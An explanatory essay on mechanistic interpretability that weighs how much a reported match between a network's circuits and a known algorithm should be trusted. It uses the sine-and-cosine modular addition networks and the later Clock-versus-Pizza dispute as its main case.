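# How surprised should we be when learned circuits match human-designed algorithms?

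## What it means for a network to match a known algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. A neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. The people who train a network therefore know what task they gave it, but usually don't know how it does the task.

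Researchers who examine trained networks often report finding a method that people already knew. They have reported trigonometry in networks that add numbers around a clock face, a simple copying rule in language models that continue repeated text, and a representation of the current board in a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. If those reports are right, networks can learn some human ideas without anyone supplying them. But the researchers knew trigonometry before they looked, and people tend to find what they look for. How impressed we should be depends on what the standard tests can establish and on how much researchers are claiming when they report a match.

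### Inside a small transformer

Most of the cases involve transformers, the design behind current language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave an influential account of how these networks compute, and compared understanding them to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

The input arrives as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be plain numbers in an arithmetic one. An embedding table replaces each token with a vector (a few hundred numbers in a small model). Each position in the row then carries its own vector up through the layers. This running vector is the residual stream, and every component works by reading from it and adding a result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vectors $h$:

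$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a score for each position it can read from, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mix of what it read, weighted by those proportions, to the current vector. Separate weights determine which positions the head reads from and what it copies from them, and researchers can study the two separately.

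The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This rule, called ReLU, lets the MLP compute functions that weighted sums alone cannot. A second set of weights combines the results, so the MLP outputs $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the network's answer.

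A network's architecture limits which algorithms it can run. A transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding, can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also learn how an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the heads that implement the copying rule for repeated text developed only in those with at least two attention layers.

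Rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that touch it, does not change the network's behaviour. Nothing in the wiring therefore ties a quantity in the stream to any one coordinate, so the researcher has to find or pick the direction to look along.

A circuit is a part of a trained network (some of its neurons, attention heads and the connections between them) that researchers credit with a particular computation. The circuits they find are usually less tidy than the word suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

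### What the tests can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as whether a square of the board is empty, from a network's internal activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input). A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe can even compute the quantity itself from more basic information that the network would carry anyway. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only the margin by which it does better on the real ones. Barez and colleagues treat probing as a good way to generate hypotheses, but would not accept it alone as evidence of a mechanism.

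In ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component (with zeros, its average value, or its value on some other input) and measure the damage. If the behaviour gets worse, it depended on the component. This reveals little about what the component was computing, and a crude overwrite can hurt a network for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so the survey recommends a comparison with randomly chosen components of the same size. An ablation that does no damage is even harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in two places. Researchers also run the reverse test, overwriting everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour.

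An intervention sets an internal activation to a chosen value, usually one taken from the same component on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This is the most demanding of the three tests because the explanation must predict the new output in advance, and that output is often a wrong answer that the network would not otherwise give. The test still covers only the activations and inputs that researchers try, and two different explanations can predict the same change.

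### Same outputs, same quantities, same steps

Exclusive-or takes two bits, A and B, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then returns 1 if the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", then returns 1 if either is 1. A third looks up the answer in a table with four entries.

All of these give the same outputs, so we cannot tell them apart from a perfect score on the task. Suppose a probe recovers both the OR and the AND from the network's middle layer, which are the same intermediate quantities as in the OR-and-AND recipe. That is better evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because anything that can be calculated from the two input bits might be recoverable there as a by-product, whether or not the answer depends on it.

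If a network takes the same steps as an algorithm, its answer should depend on the same intermediate values, and an intervention can test this. For example, an algorithm can compute XOR from the OR and the AND of A and B. When A=1 and B=0, the OR is 1, the AND is 0 and the answer is 1. If the network uses this algorithm, overwriting the part that supposedly holds the AND with its value from a run on A=1, B=1 should flip the answer to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps that give the same answer as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The test is based on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network when interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

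The word "match" is best kept for the claim about steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its stages correspond to the model's own internal stages. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to locate the difference. Researchers know a network's lowest level completely because they can read every weight, and they generally know the highest level, which is the problem the network solves. The dispute is about the middle level, the algorithm.

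A network's outputs can be evidence of which algorithm it uses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that algorithms leave behavioural signatures in edge cases and in how they fail. For example, two methods of addition that agree on every easy sum may make different mistakes on hard ones.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises the question of what it takes for two circuits to count as the same. The answer depends on how finely one describes them. Many more circuits would fit the description "it uses trigonometry" than would fit a formula with every coefficient filled in, so a match to the vague description should impress us less, even when both descriptions are true.

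### Two directions of search

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods into two kinds. In a "where-then-what" search, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. In a "what-then-where" search, they write down a candidate algorithm and then look for a part of the network that behaves like it.

A typical where-then-what study starts with a behaviour and a set of inputs that produce it. An automatic procedure might work backwards from the output, overwriting one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference. The researchers check how often the surviving circuit and the full network give different answers (the circuit error), then try to label each component by what it does, often by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Their expectations can influence the result early, when they choose a narrow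 set of inputs on which the results look tidy or set the threshold below which a connection counts as negligible. Expectations have more room to influence the labels, because a low circuit error is evidence that the circuit contains the right components but not that their labels are correct.

In what-then-where searches, by contrast, expectation enters openly at the start, because the researcher proposes the candidate algorithm. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and that earlier work proposed a handful by hand. Such a search cannot find an algorithm that nobody thought of. But the prediction is fixed in advance, which is very valuable, though less so if the search for a location is very flexible. Some methods, for example, use gradient descent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks, to find the combination of activations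 that best fits the candidate.

In a game psychologists use to study how people test their beliefs, a player tries to guess a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and hearing whether each one fits. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and the player suspects "even numbers going up by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 can't reveal the mistake, because both triples fit both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 50 would reveal it, because that triple fits only the real rule. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) define confirmation bias as seeking evidence that supports a belief over evidence that challenges it. They found it in eleven language models playing this game, and prompts adapted from remedies for human players raised the models' average success from 42% to 56%. An interpretability researcher shows the same bias by testing a circuit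 only on inputs where the favoured algorithm should do well.

Some evidence counts against bias, though. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the study of circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that they had expected "something quite messy" inside an image classifier but found orderly structure. This included features they had not anticipated at all, such as neurons that respond when one side of a patch has fine texture and the other side coarse. They also used their understanding of one circuit, a curve detector, to rebuild it by setting all the weights by hand. The copy behaved much like the original, which would have been hard to achieve if they had only been projecting their expectations onto the network.

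### Where a match can come from

If a careful study reports that a network uses a known algorithm, the match could have come from any of three sources, or a combination of them.

A network may match a known algorithm because the task allows few solutions. If every compact way of doing the task on this kind of hardware involves the same ingredients, then mathematicians and training will both end up with them, and the match is evidence about the task. Or the task may allow many solutions, with the architecture, the data, or a penalty on large weights leading training to favour this one. The match may also come from the analyst's choices, if this was the algorithm they tried and their method was lenient enough to accept it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, lists separating accurate explanations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges. An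 analyst's tools can also impose assumptions on the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts on the assumption that only a few are active at once and that they add up linearly, so whatever they find will have that structure.

Studying one network is a poor way to tell these apart. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how training produces what researchers find, criticizes most interpretability work for being descriptive. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger version or in the same model trained from a different random start.

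The universality hypothesis holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues stated it as one of three deliberately speculative claims. They had found curve detectors and texture-contrast neurons in four families of image networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Six years later, Barez and colleagues divided the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that networks converge on similar algorithms, has fair support from patterns that recur across models. There is less support for the strong version, that the internal representations themselves converge, and recent work has found the evidence for it fragile.

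Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as convergence. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained networks share features only up to a rotation, so they look different until they are aligned. Similarly, one group's results on modular addition looked like a counterexample to universality, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives evidence that the supposedly different networks share an underlying geometry.

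Universality partly helps to distinguish the three sources of a match, which are the task, the training and the analyst's method. A structure that appears in every architecture that can do the task is probably there because of the task. One that appears only in some architectures, or only under some training settings, owes more to training. Either pattern could still be an artifact of the analyst's method. A method that finds sine waves whether or not they are there will find them in networks trained from every random start, which makes them look universal. To catch this error, the analyst can run the method on a null model, a network known not to contain the algorithm, and check whether the method still finds it.

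### Surprise at the fact and surprise at the report

We can be surprised that a network uses a known algorithm, or by a report that it does. We can distinguish the two with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Say that before anyone looks, there is a 0.3 chance that a network of some type uses a particular known algorithm. Say also that the researchers' test detects a true match 95% of the time, and reports a match in 30% of the networks that have none. Out of 1,000 networks, 300 have the algorithm and the test flags 285 of them. Of the other 700, the test flags 210. The probability that a reported match is real is then

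$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.95\times 0.3}{0.95\times 0.3 + 0.30\times 0.7} = \frac{285}{495} \approx 0.58$$

If the false-positive rate falls to 2%, the test wrongly flags only 14 networks, and the probability becomes 285/299, or about 0.95. The two cases are otherwise identical, including in the test's true-positive rate.

With the lenient test, about half of all studies would report a match, so a report is unsurprising and makes a real match not much more likely than not. With the strict test, reports are rarer, and one leaves little doubt that the match is real. The prior also matters. If the task all but forces the algorithm, so that the prior is 0.9, a report from even the lenient test raises the probability to about 0.97. That report is credible but unsurprising, because most of the confidence comes from the prior.

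The relevant false-positive rate is that of the whole research process, which can be much higher than that of a single test. Suppose a researcher tries ten wrong algorithms on a network, each with an independent 2% chance of passing, and writes up whichever one passes. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Replacing the 2% with 18% and keeping the other numbers the same lowers the 0.95 to about 0.69. Selective publication also raises the false-positive rate, and Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples, unreported failures and missing baselines among the field's current habits. The individual tests may also be unreliable. Researchers have used sufficiently flexible methods to find an algorithm in a network with random weights, and Méloux and colleagues found incompatible algorithms that passed the same test perfectly in the same small network.

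### Whether to expect readable algorithms at all

The 0.3 is the assumed probability that a person could write down what goes on inside a network, and people disagree about how high it should be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the class to future work. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but which no amount of translation or effort would make intelligible to people. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if something like the weak form holds. That is not evidence that it does hold, and they acknowledge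 that they offer no arguments for it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field has the wrong expectations. They write that the belief that AI reasoning runs on specific processes a human could grasp is "just that: an assumption". They compare large models to weather systems, which meteorologists do not study molecule by molecule. They also argue that because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, a model whose behaviour could be captured in a paragraph could presumably have been far smaller. They quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation will also tend to leave out the odd cases, where the risks often are.

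Williams and colleagues reject the criticism that looking for mechanisms means reducing everything to its smallest parts. Mechanisms exist at many levels, in biology as in networks, and an explanation in terms of large components is just as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons. They also doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. This view makes it easier to be optimistic about understanding networks, since a network only has to be understandable at some level and for some purpose. It also means that a reported match establishes less, since it may hold only at that level and for that purpose.

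The compression argument seems strong for a frontier language model as a whole, but weak for most of the networks in which researchers have reported known algorithms. Adding two numbers around a clock face, for example, takes one line of code. That behaviour is compressible whatever the network is doing, so the argument doesn't rule out a short explanation of the mechanism, though nothing guarantees one either. Hinton's remark has a similar limit, because it concerns tasks for which nobody has simple rules, such as recognising pedestrians. A network can match a known algorithm only on a task that people have already worked out how to do, so a run of matches is poor evidence about the tasks Hinton described.

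## Modular addition by sines and cosines

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The modulus is the number at which the count starts again. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 equals 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

Researchers became interested in networks that do this because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting them right. Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular addition and similar tasks.

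Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and its output was a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it for 40,000 passes through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights so that only the useful ones stay large. After about 1,400 passes, the network had memorised its training pairs but did worse than random guessing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

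The network's input does not encode that 6 comes after 5. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own entry in the embedding table, so the network has to learn any order among the numbers from the sums in the training data.

### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, each number $a$ is placed on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle $k$ times and ends back at the start. Adding 113 to a number therefore leaves its position unchanged, as addition modulo 113 requires.

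First, the embedding table converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few frequencies. This step is easier than it sounds, because the table needs only 113 entries and can store one set of values as easily as another.

Next, the attention heads and the MLP combine the two angles. Write $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is the angle of the sum. The angle-addition identities from school trigonometry are then

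$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

This is the hard step because it multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, and a transformer mostly computes weighted sums. An attention head can do some of the multiplying, since it scales the values it receives by an attention proportion that also depends on the input. The ReLU neurons do more of it, approximately.

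The output weights then score each candidate answer $c$ with a third identity:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The candidate $c$ is not an input, so the output weights can store $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ as fixed numbers. This step therefore needs only a weighted sum. The network then adds the scores from its frequencies to get the logit for $c$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here happens only when $c$ is the right answer.

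### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but in practice some wrong answers score too close to the right one. In the earlier example of 60 + 70, where the right answer is 17, frequency 14 gives the candidate 17 a score of 1. The candidate 9 is eight places away, and 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full cycle of 113, so it scores 0.998.

But at frequency 35, the candidate 9 lands almost opposite the correct answer on the circle and scores −0.990. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong candidates, and adding the scores across frequencies cancels many of these errors. The table uses the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, weighted equally for simplicity.

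| Candidate | Freq. 14 | Freq. 35 | Freq. 41 | Freq. 42 | Freq. 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

(The paper gives −0.56 for the last cosine in the bottom row, which appears to be an error.) None of the 112 wrong answers scores above 2.59, so the right answer's lead has grown from less than 0.002 to about 2.4. A network could also widen the lead by making its weights much larger, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

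### The evidence inside the network

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of sine and cosine waves, so finding waves in a network is informative only if there are few of them. A random embedding table would need all 56 distinct frequencies in roughly equal amounts. In the trained table, only six were more than negligible, and the rest of the network used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The attention patterns and the neurons' activations were also periodic. These patterns were the first of four lines of evidence.

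The second piece of evidence came from the weights that turn neuron activations into logits. If the explanation is right, this large matrix should contain just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. These patterns reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each pattern also has a corresponding direction in the space of neuron activations, along which the activations should follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A single term of the predicted kind accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each direction. This is better evidence than a successful probe because the directions came from the network's own weights, not from training a probe to find the target.

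Nanda and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

The last evidence came from replacing or removing parts of the network's computation. When the researchers replaced each of those 433 neurons with its formula, accuracy did not change and the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Erasing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

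One of their more striking results is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses this algorithm. Performance often improved when they deleted everything the explanation treated as irrelevant. For example, keeping only the five frequencies in the logits cut the loss by 70%. But the algorithm is a correct way to add, so pushing a fairly good network's outputs towards it will tend to improve them whether or not the network uses it.

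The concentration in five frequencies is much harder to explain away. A network that answered from a perfect lookup table would give one high logit to the right answer and equal low logits to the other 112. Its logits would also be a sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ terms, but with all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so any five would explain 5/56 of the variance, or about 9%. In the real network, the five explained 95%. The ablation also distinguishes the two networks, since deleting five frequencies from the lookup table would have little effect.

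During the first 1,400 passes of training, while the network was memorising, deleting the five frequencies had little effect on its performance on the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the deletion did more and more damage, although the network's performance without the deletion hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues infer that the trigonometric circuit was forming alongside the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped when weight decay removed them. The deletion did not cause this damage in a network trained without weight decay, which never generalised.

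Oddly, the ablations delete wave patterns from a component's activations across all 12,769 input pairs at once, which can't be done while the network processes a single pair. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda called this "reasonable to take issue with".

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and on 27 others that had more training data, a second layer, a modulus of 53 or 109, or dropout (switching off random neurons during training) in place of weight decay. They concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm, with different frequencies each time. In 23 of the 27 networks, the predicted cosines explained 84–99% of the variance in the logits. The figure was 71–74% for three networks trained with light dropout and 64% for one trained on 80% of the pairs. For that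 one, the analysis may have missed a frequency, or the network may also have been doing something else.

### Why waves suit the task

Whatever $a$ and $b$ are, increasing $a$ by one increases the answer by one (with wrap-around), so a good internal code for numbers is one in which adding one always has the same simple effect. Shifting a pattern of 113 values by one place usually produces a new pattern that cannot be built from the old one. But any shifted copy of a sine or cosine is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of that frequency, so a network that stores just those two values can represent every shift as a rotation. The only other pairs of patterns with this property are mixtures of the same two.

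The symmetry also explains why the frequencies differ between runs. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 14 only shuffles the labels, and sums still come out right under the new labels. Frequency 1 under one labelling is frequency 14 under another, so neither is better suited to the task.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the problem without any training. Gromov's network has one layer of hidden neurons, each of which squares its input, and the weights into a neuron are cosines of one frequency with two random offsets $\varphi$ and $\psi$. The neuron therefore computes

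$$\left(\cos(w_k a+\varphi) + \cos(w_k b+\psi)\right)^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives several terms, including $\cos(w_k(a+b)+\varphi+\psi)$. If the output weight for candidate $c$ is $\cos(w_k c+\varphi+\psi)$, the offsets cancel and leave $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same score as before. The other terms keep random offsets, so they average out over many neurons.

The construction assumes a wide layer of neurons that square their input. It is approximate and becomes more accurate as the layer gets wider. It also works with ReLU neurons but needs more of them. Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found periodic weights whose offsets roughly obeyed the same rule. Nanda's transformers never generalised without some form of regularisation, but Gromov's networks learned these weights even under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large weights is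 not always necessary. Gromov already knew of Nanda's result from an earlier blog post, so this was not a blind prediction.

Gromov's solution shows that waves can do the job in a small network. It doesn't show that training should prefer them.

### Why training might choose them

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues took up that question in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit. Doubling all the weights would widen every gap, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. Training with a very small penalty on large weights favours solutions with the largest margin.

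They studied the same kind of squaring network as Gromov did. For inputs $a$ and $b$, one neuron adds $(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$ to the logit of $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights. Only the cross term, $2u_a v_b w_c$, depends on both inputs, so only that term can help identify their sum. Averaged over all inputs, its contribution to the right answer's logit is a sum over frequencies, with each contributing the product of its strengths in $u$, $v$ and $w$.

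Suppose a neuron splits a fixed total of squared weights equally among four frequencies. Each strength is half what it would be if the neuron used just one frequency. Each product of three strengths is then an eighth as large. The four products add up to half of what a single frequency would give, so the best neuron puts all its weight into one frequency.

The best network then has to combine such neurons so that every wrong answer scores far below the right one. Using all the frequencies equally achieves this. With a modulus of 113, the 56 cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. Morwani and colleagues proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron.

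The theorem assumes at least $4(p-1)$ neurons for a prime modulus $p$ (448 for 113), training on every possible pair, a particular measure of weight size, and a penalty that shrinks towards zero. It describes the best solution but doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach it. In the paper's experiments, trained networks did approach the predicted margin. Nanda's transformer meets few of these conditions, and it used five frequencies, whereas the theorem's solution uses all 56. The theorem makes the use of sines and cosines much less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why that transformer used so few frequencies.

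Morwani and colleagues also built a network of the same type that gets every sum right without concentrating on a few frequencies. It has a smaller margin, which they argue is why training does not reach it. So the task alone does not force a network to use sinusoids, even with this very simple architecture. The task's symmetry makes sinusoids efficient, and training tends toward efficient solutions.

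Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers. Their version needs at least $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, each of which raises its input to the power $k$. They tested it on sums of four numbers with a modulus of 47, using 2,944 neurons. After training, each neuron had nearly all of its strength in one frequency, whereas a neuron with random weights would have about 16% in its largest frequency, on average. The neurons covered every frequency almost evenly. The team also saw cosine patterns in the attention weights of one-layer transformers, which the theorem does not cover.

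Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, describe networks that put the 97 numbers of addition modulo 97 on a circle in two dimensions. Another theory of training seems to predict a 96-dimensional arrangement instead, because networks in ordinary classification often spread their $K$ classes as far apart as possible, which takes $K-1$ dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang calculate that the 96-dimensional arrangement would lower the loss by only a bounded amount, while the reduction in weight size from using a circle grows in proportion to the number of classes. Even weak weight decay is then enough to favor the circle, and the strength required falls as the number of classes rises.

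They start from the observation that the output weights of a trained network lie in a plane. From this, and the assumption that the network's final activations line up with those weights, they prove that the best arrangement is a regular polygon. This explains well why a flat arrangement would be evenly spaced and why it would be better than a high-dimensional one. It explains less fully how training finds the plane, and it fits a network with one frequency better than it fits Nanda's, whose output weights span ten dimensions.

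Researchers are still working out how gradient descent gets to the waves from random weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of learning in two-layer networks in which the frequencies emerge one after another. It also lists four other explanations for the waves and calls finding the precise one an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, where the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights. Nanda recalled a hint of this in the AXRP interview. He said that directions in the embedding that ended up representing a given wave already leaned towards it before training, although he could not remember exactly how he had checked.

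Two papers from later in 2026 warn against treating the outcome as inevitable. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a network with just one neuron can fail to settle on a single frequency under several versions of gradient descent. Training alone therefore does not guarantee this pattern, though the result doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which requires hundreds of neurons for a modulus like 113. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that the theory of He and colleagues breaks the weights into waves from the start, and so presupposes that waves are relevant to the problem. The paper tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

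### Whether the researchers expected it

That complaint applies to the theorists, who knew the answer by then, but Nanda and colleagues seem to have noticed periodic patterns before they chose a Fourier basis. According to the credits in their paper, Tom Lieberum found "the surprising periodicity" inside the network early in the project, and Nanda worked out the algorithm. In a later talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that the first hints were circular and periodic patterns in the embedding. He turned to Fourier transforms because they are the standard tool for periodic things.

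Nanda told AXRP that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the explanation. By then the algorithm seemed obvious to him, but he said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He was recalling his own judgement after the work had succeeded, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. The credits support his account, but the credits come from the same team.

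Other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Tan and colleagues found their circles with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and doesn't assume waves. The Fourier analysis could also have failed, and would have if the network had learned a lookup table. Nanda also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the algorithm independently, which suggests that it was not one person's peculiar reading of the weights. But it also means that someone could have had the algorithm in mind before looking, even if Nanda did not.

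Bias is also a weaker explanation here because there was no standard algorithm to look for. No textbook teaches people to add with cosines. A person adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, which relies on the numbers having sizes, but the network received only arbitrary symbols. The mathematics that the network matched is in textbooks, since the identities are school trigonometry and mathematicians routinely treat wrap-around addition as rotation. But Nanda assembled it into a procedure for adding two numbers only after studying the network.

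In 2022, it was reasonable to be surprised that a network had learned to add with sinusoids. It is much less reasonable now, at least for small networks trained with weight decay on this task, because the symmetry and the margin results both point to sinusoids. Another report of sinusoids in such a network would be easy to believe and would teach us little. The theory gives less support to the more specific claim that the network multiplies them using the trigonometric identities taught in school. Morwani and colleagues note that the same cosines allow other natural algorithms, and Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some trained networks use one of these, which they named the Pizza.

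## Later disputes over how the addition networks work

The trigonometric algorithm requires multiplication, and the attention heads in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied could help perform it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network would do without that help.

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed all the attention proportions at the same value, so the heads could only add their inputs together. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles in their embedding tables. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and that the network with fixed attention used a different one. They named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

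If they were right, a small change in the architecture is enough to change the algorithm, so a match in one network is weak evidence about similar networks. Later researchers re-examined nearly identical networks, and in one case the same files, and reached different conclusions.

### Averaging two points on a circle

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half of 2 + 4. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. So the direction of the midpoint gives the sum, and a network can find the midpoint by averaging the two embeddings.

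On a clock face, 8 + 10 also equals 6, but the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "Pizza".

The general rule follows from the school formulas for adding two cosines or two sines. Writing $w$ for $w_k$, the average of the two embeddings is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

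The vector on the right points at half the angle of the sum. The size of the number in front of it is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the number's sign shows which of the two opposite slices the midpoint is in.

To score the answers, the network needs the full angle and has to ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, and ReLU neurons can easily produce them, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Applying this to the averaged vector gives approximately $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b))$. Doing the same after an eighth of a turn gives the matching sine. The output weights then work as they do in the Clock, so the logit for candidate $c$ is

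$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The Clock's logit is the same expression without the first factor. That factor doesn't depend on $c$, so it never changes which candidate gets the highest logit from a circle, but it can shrink that candidate's margin over the others to almost zero.

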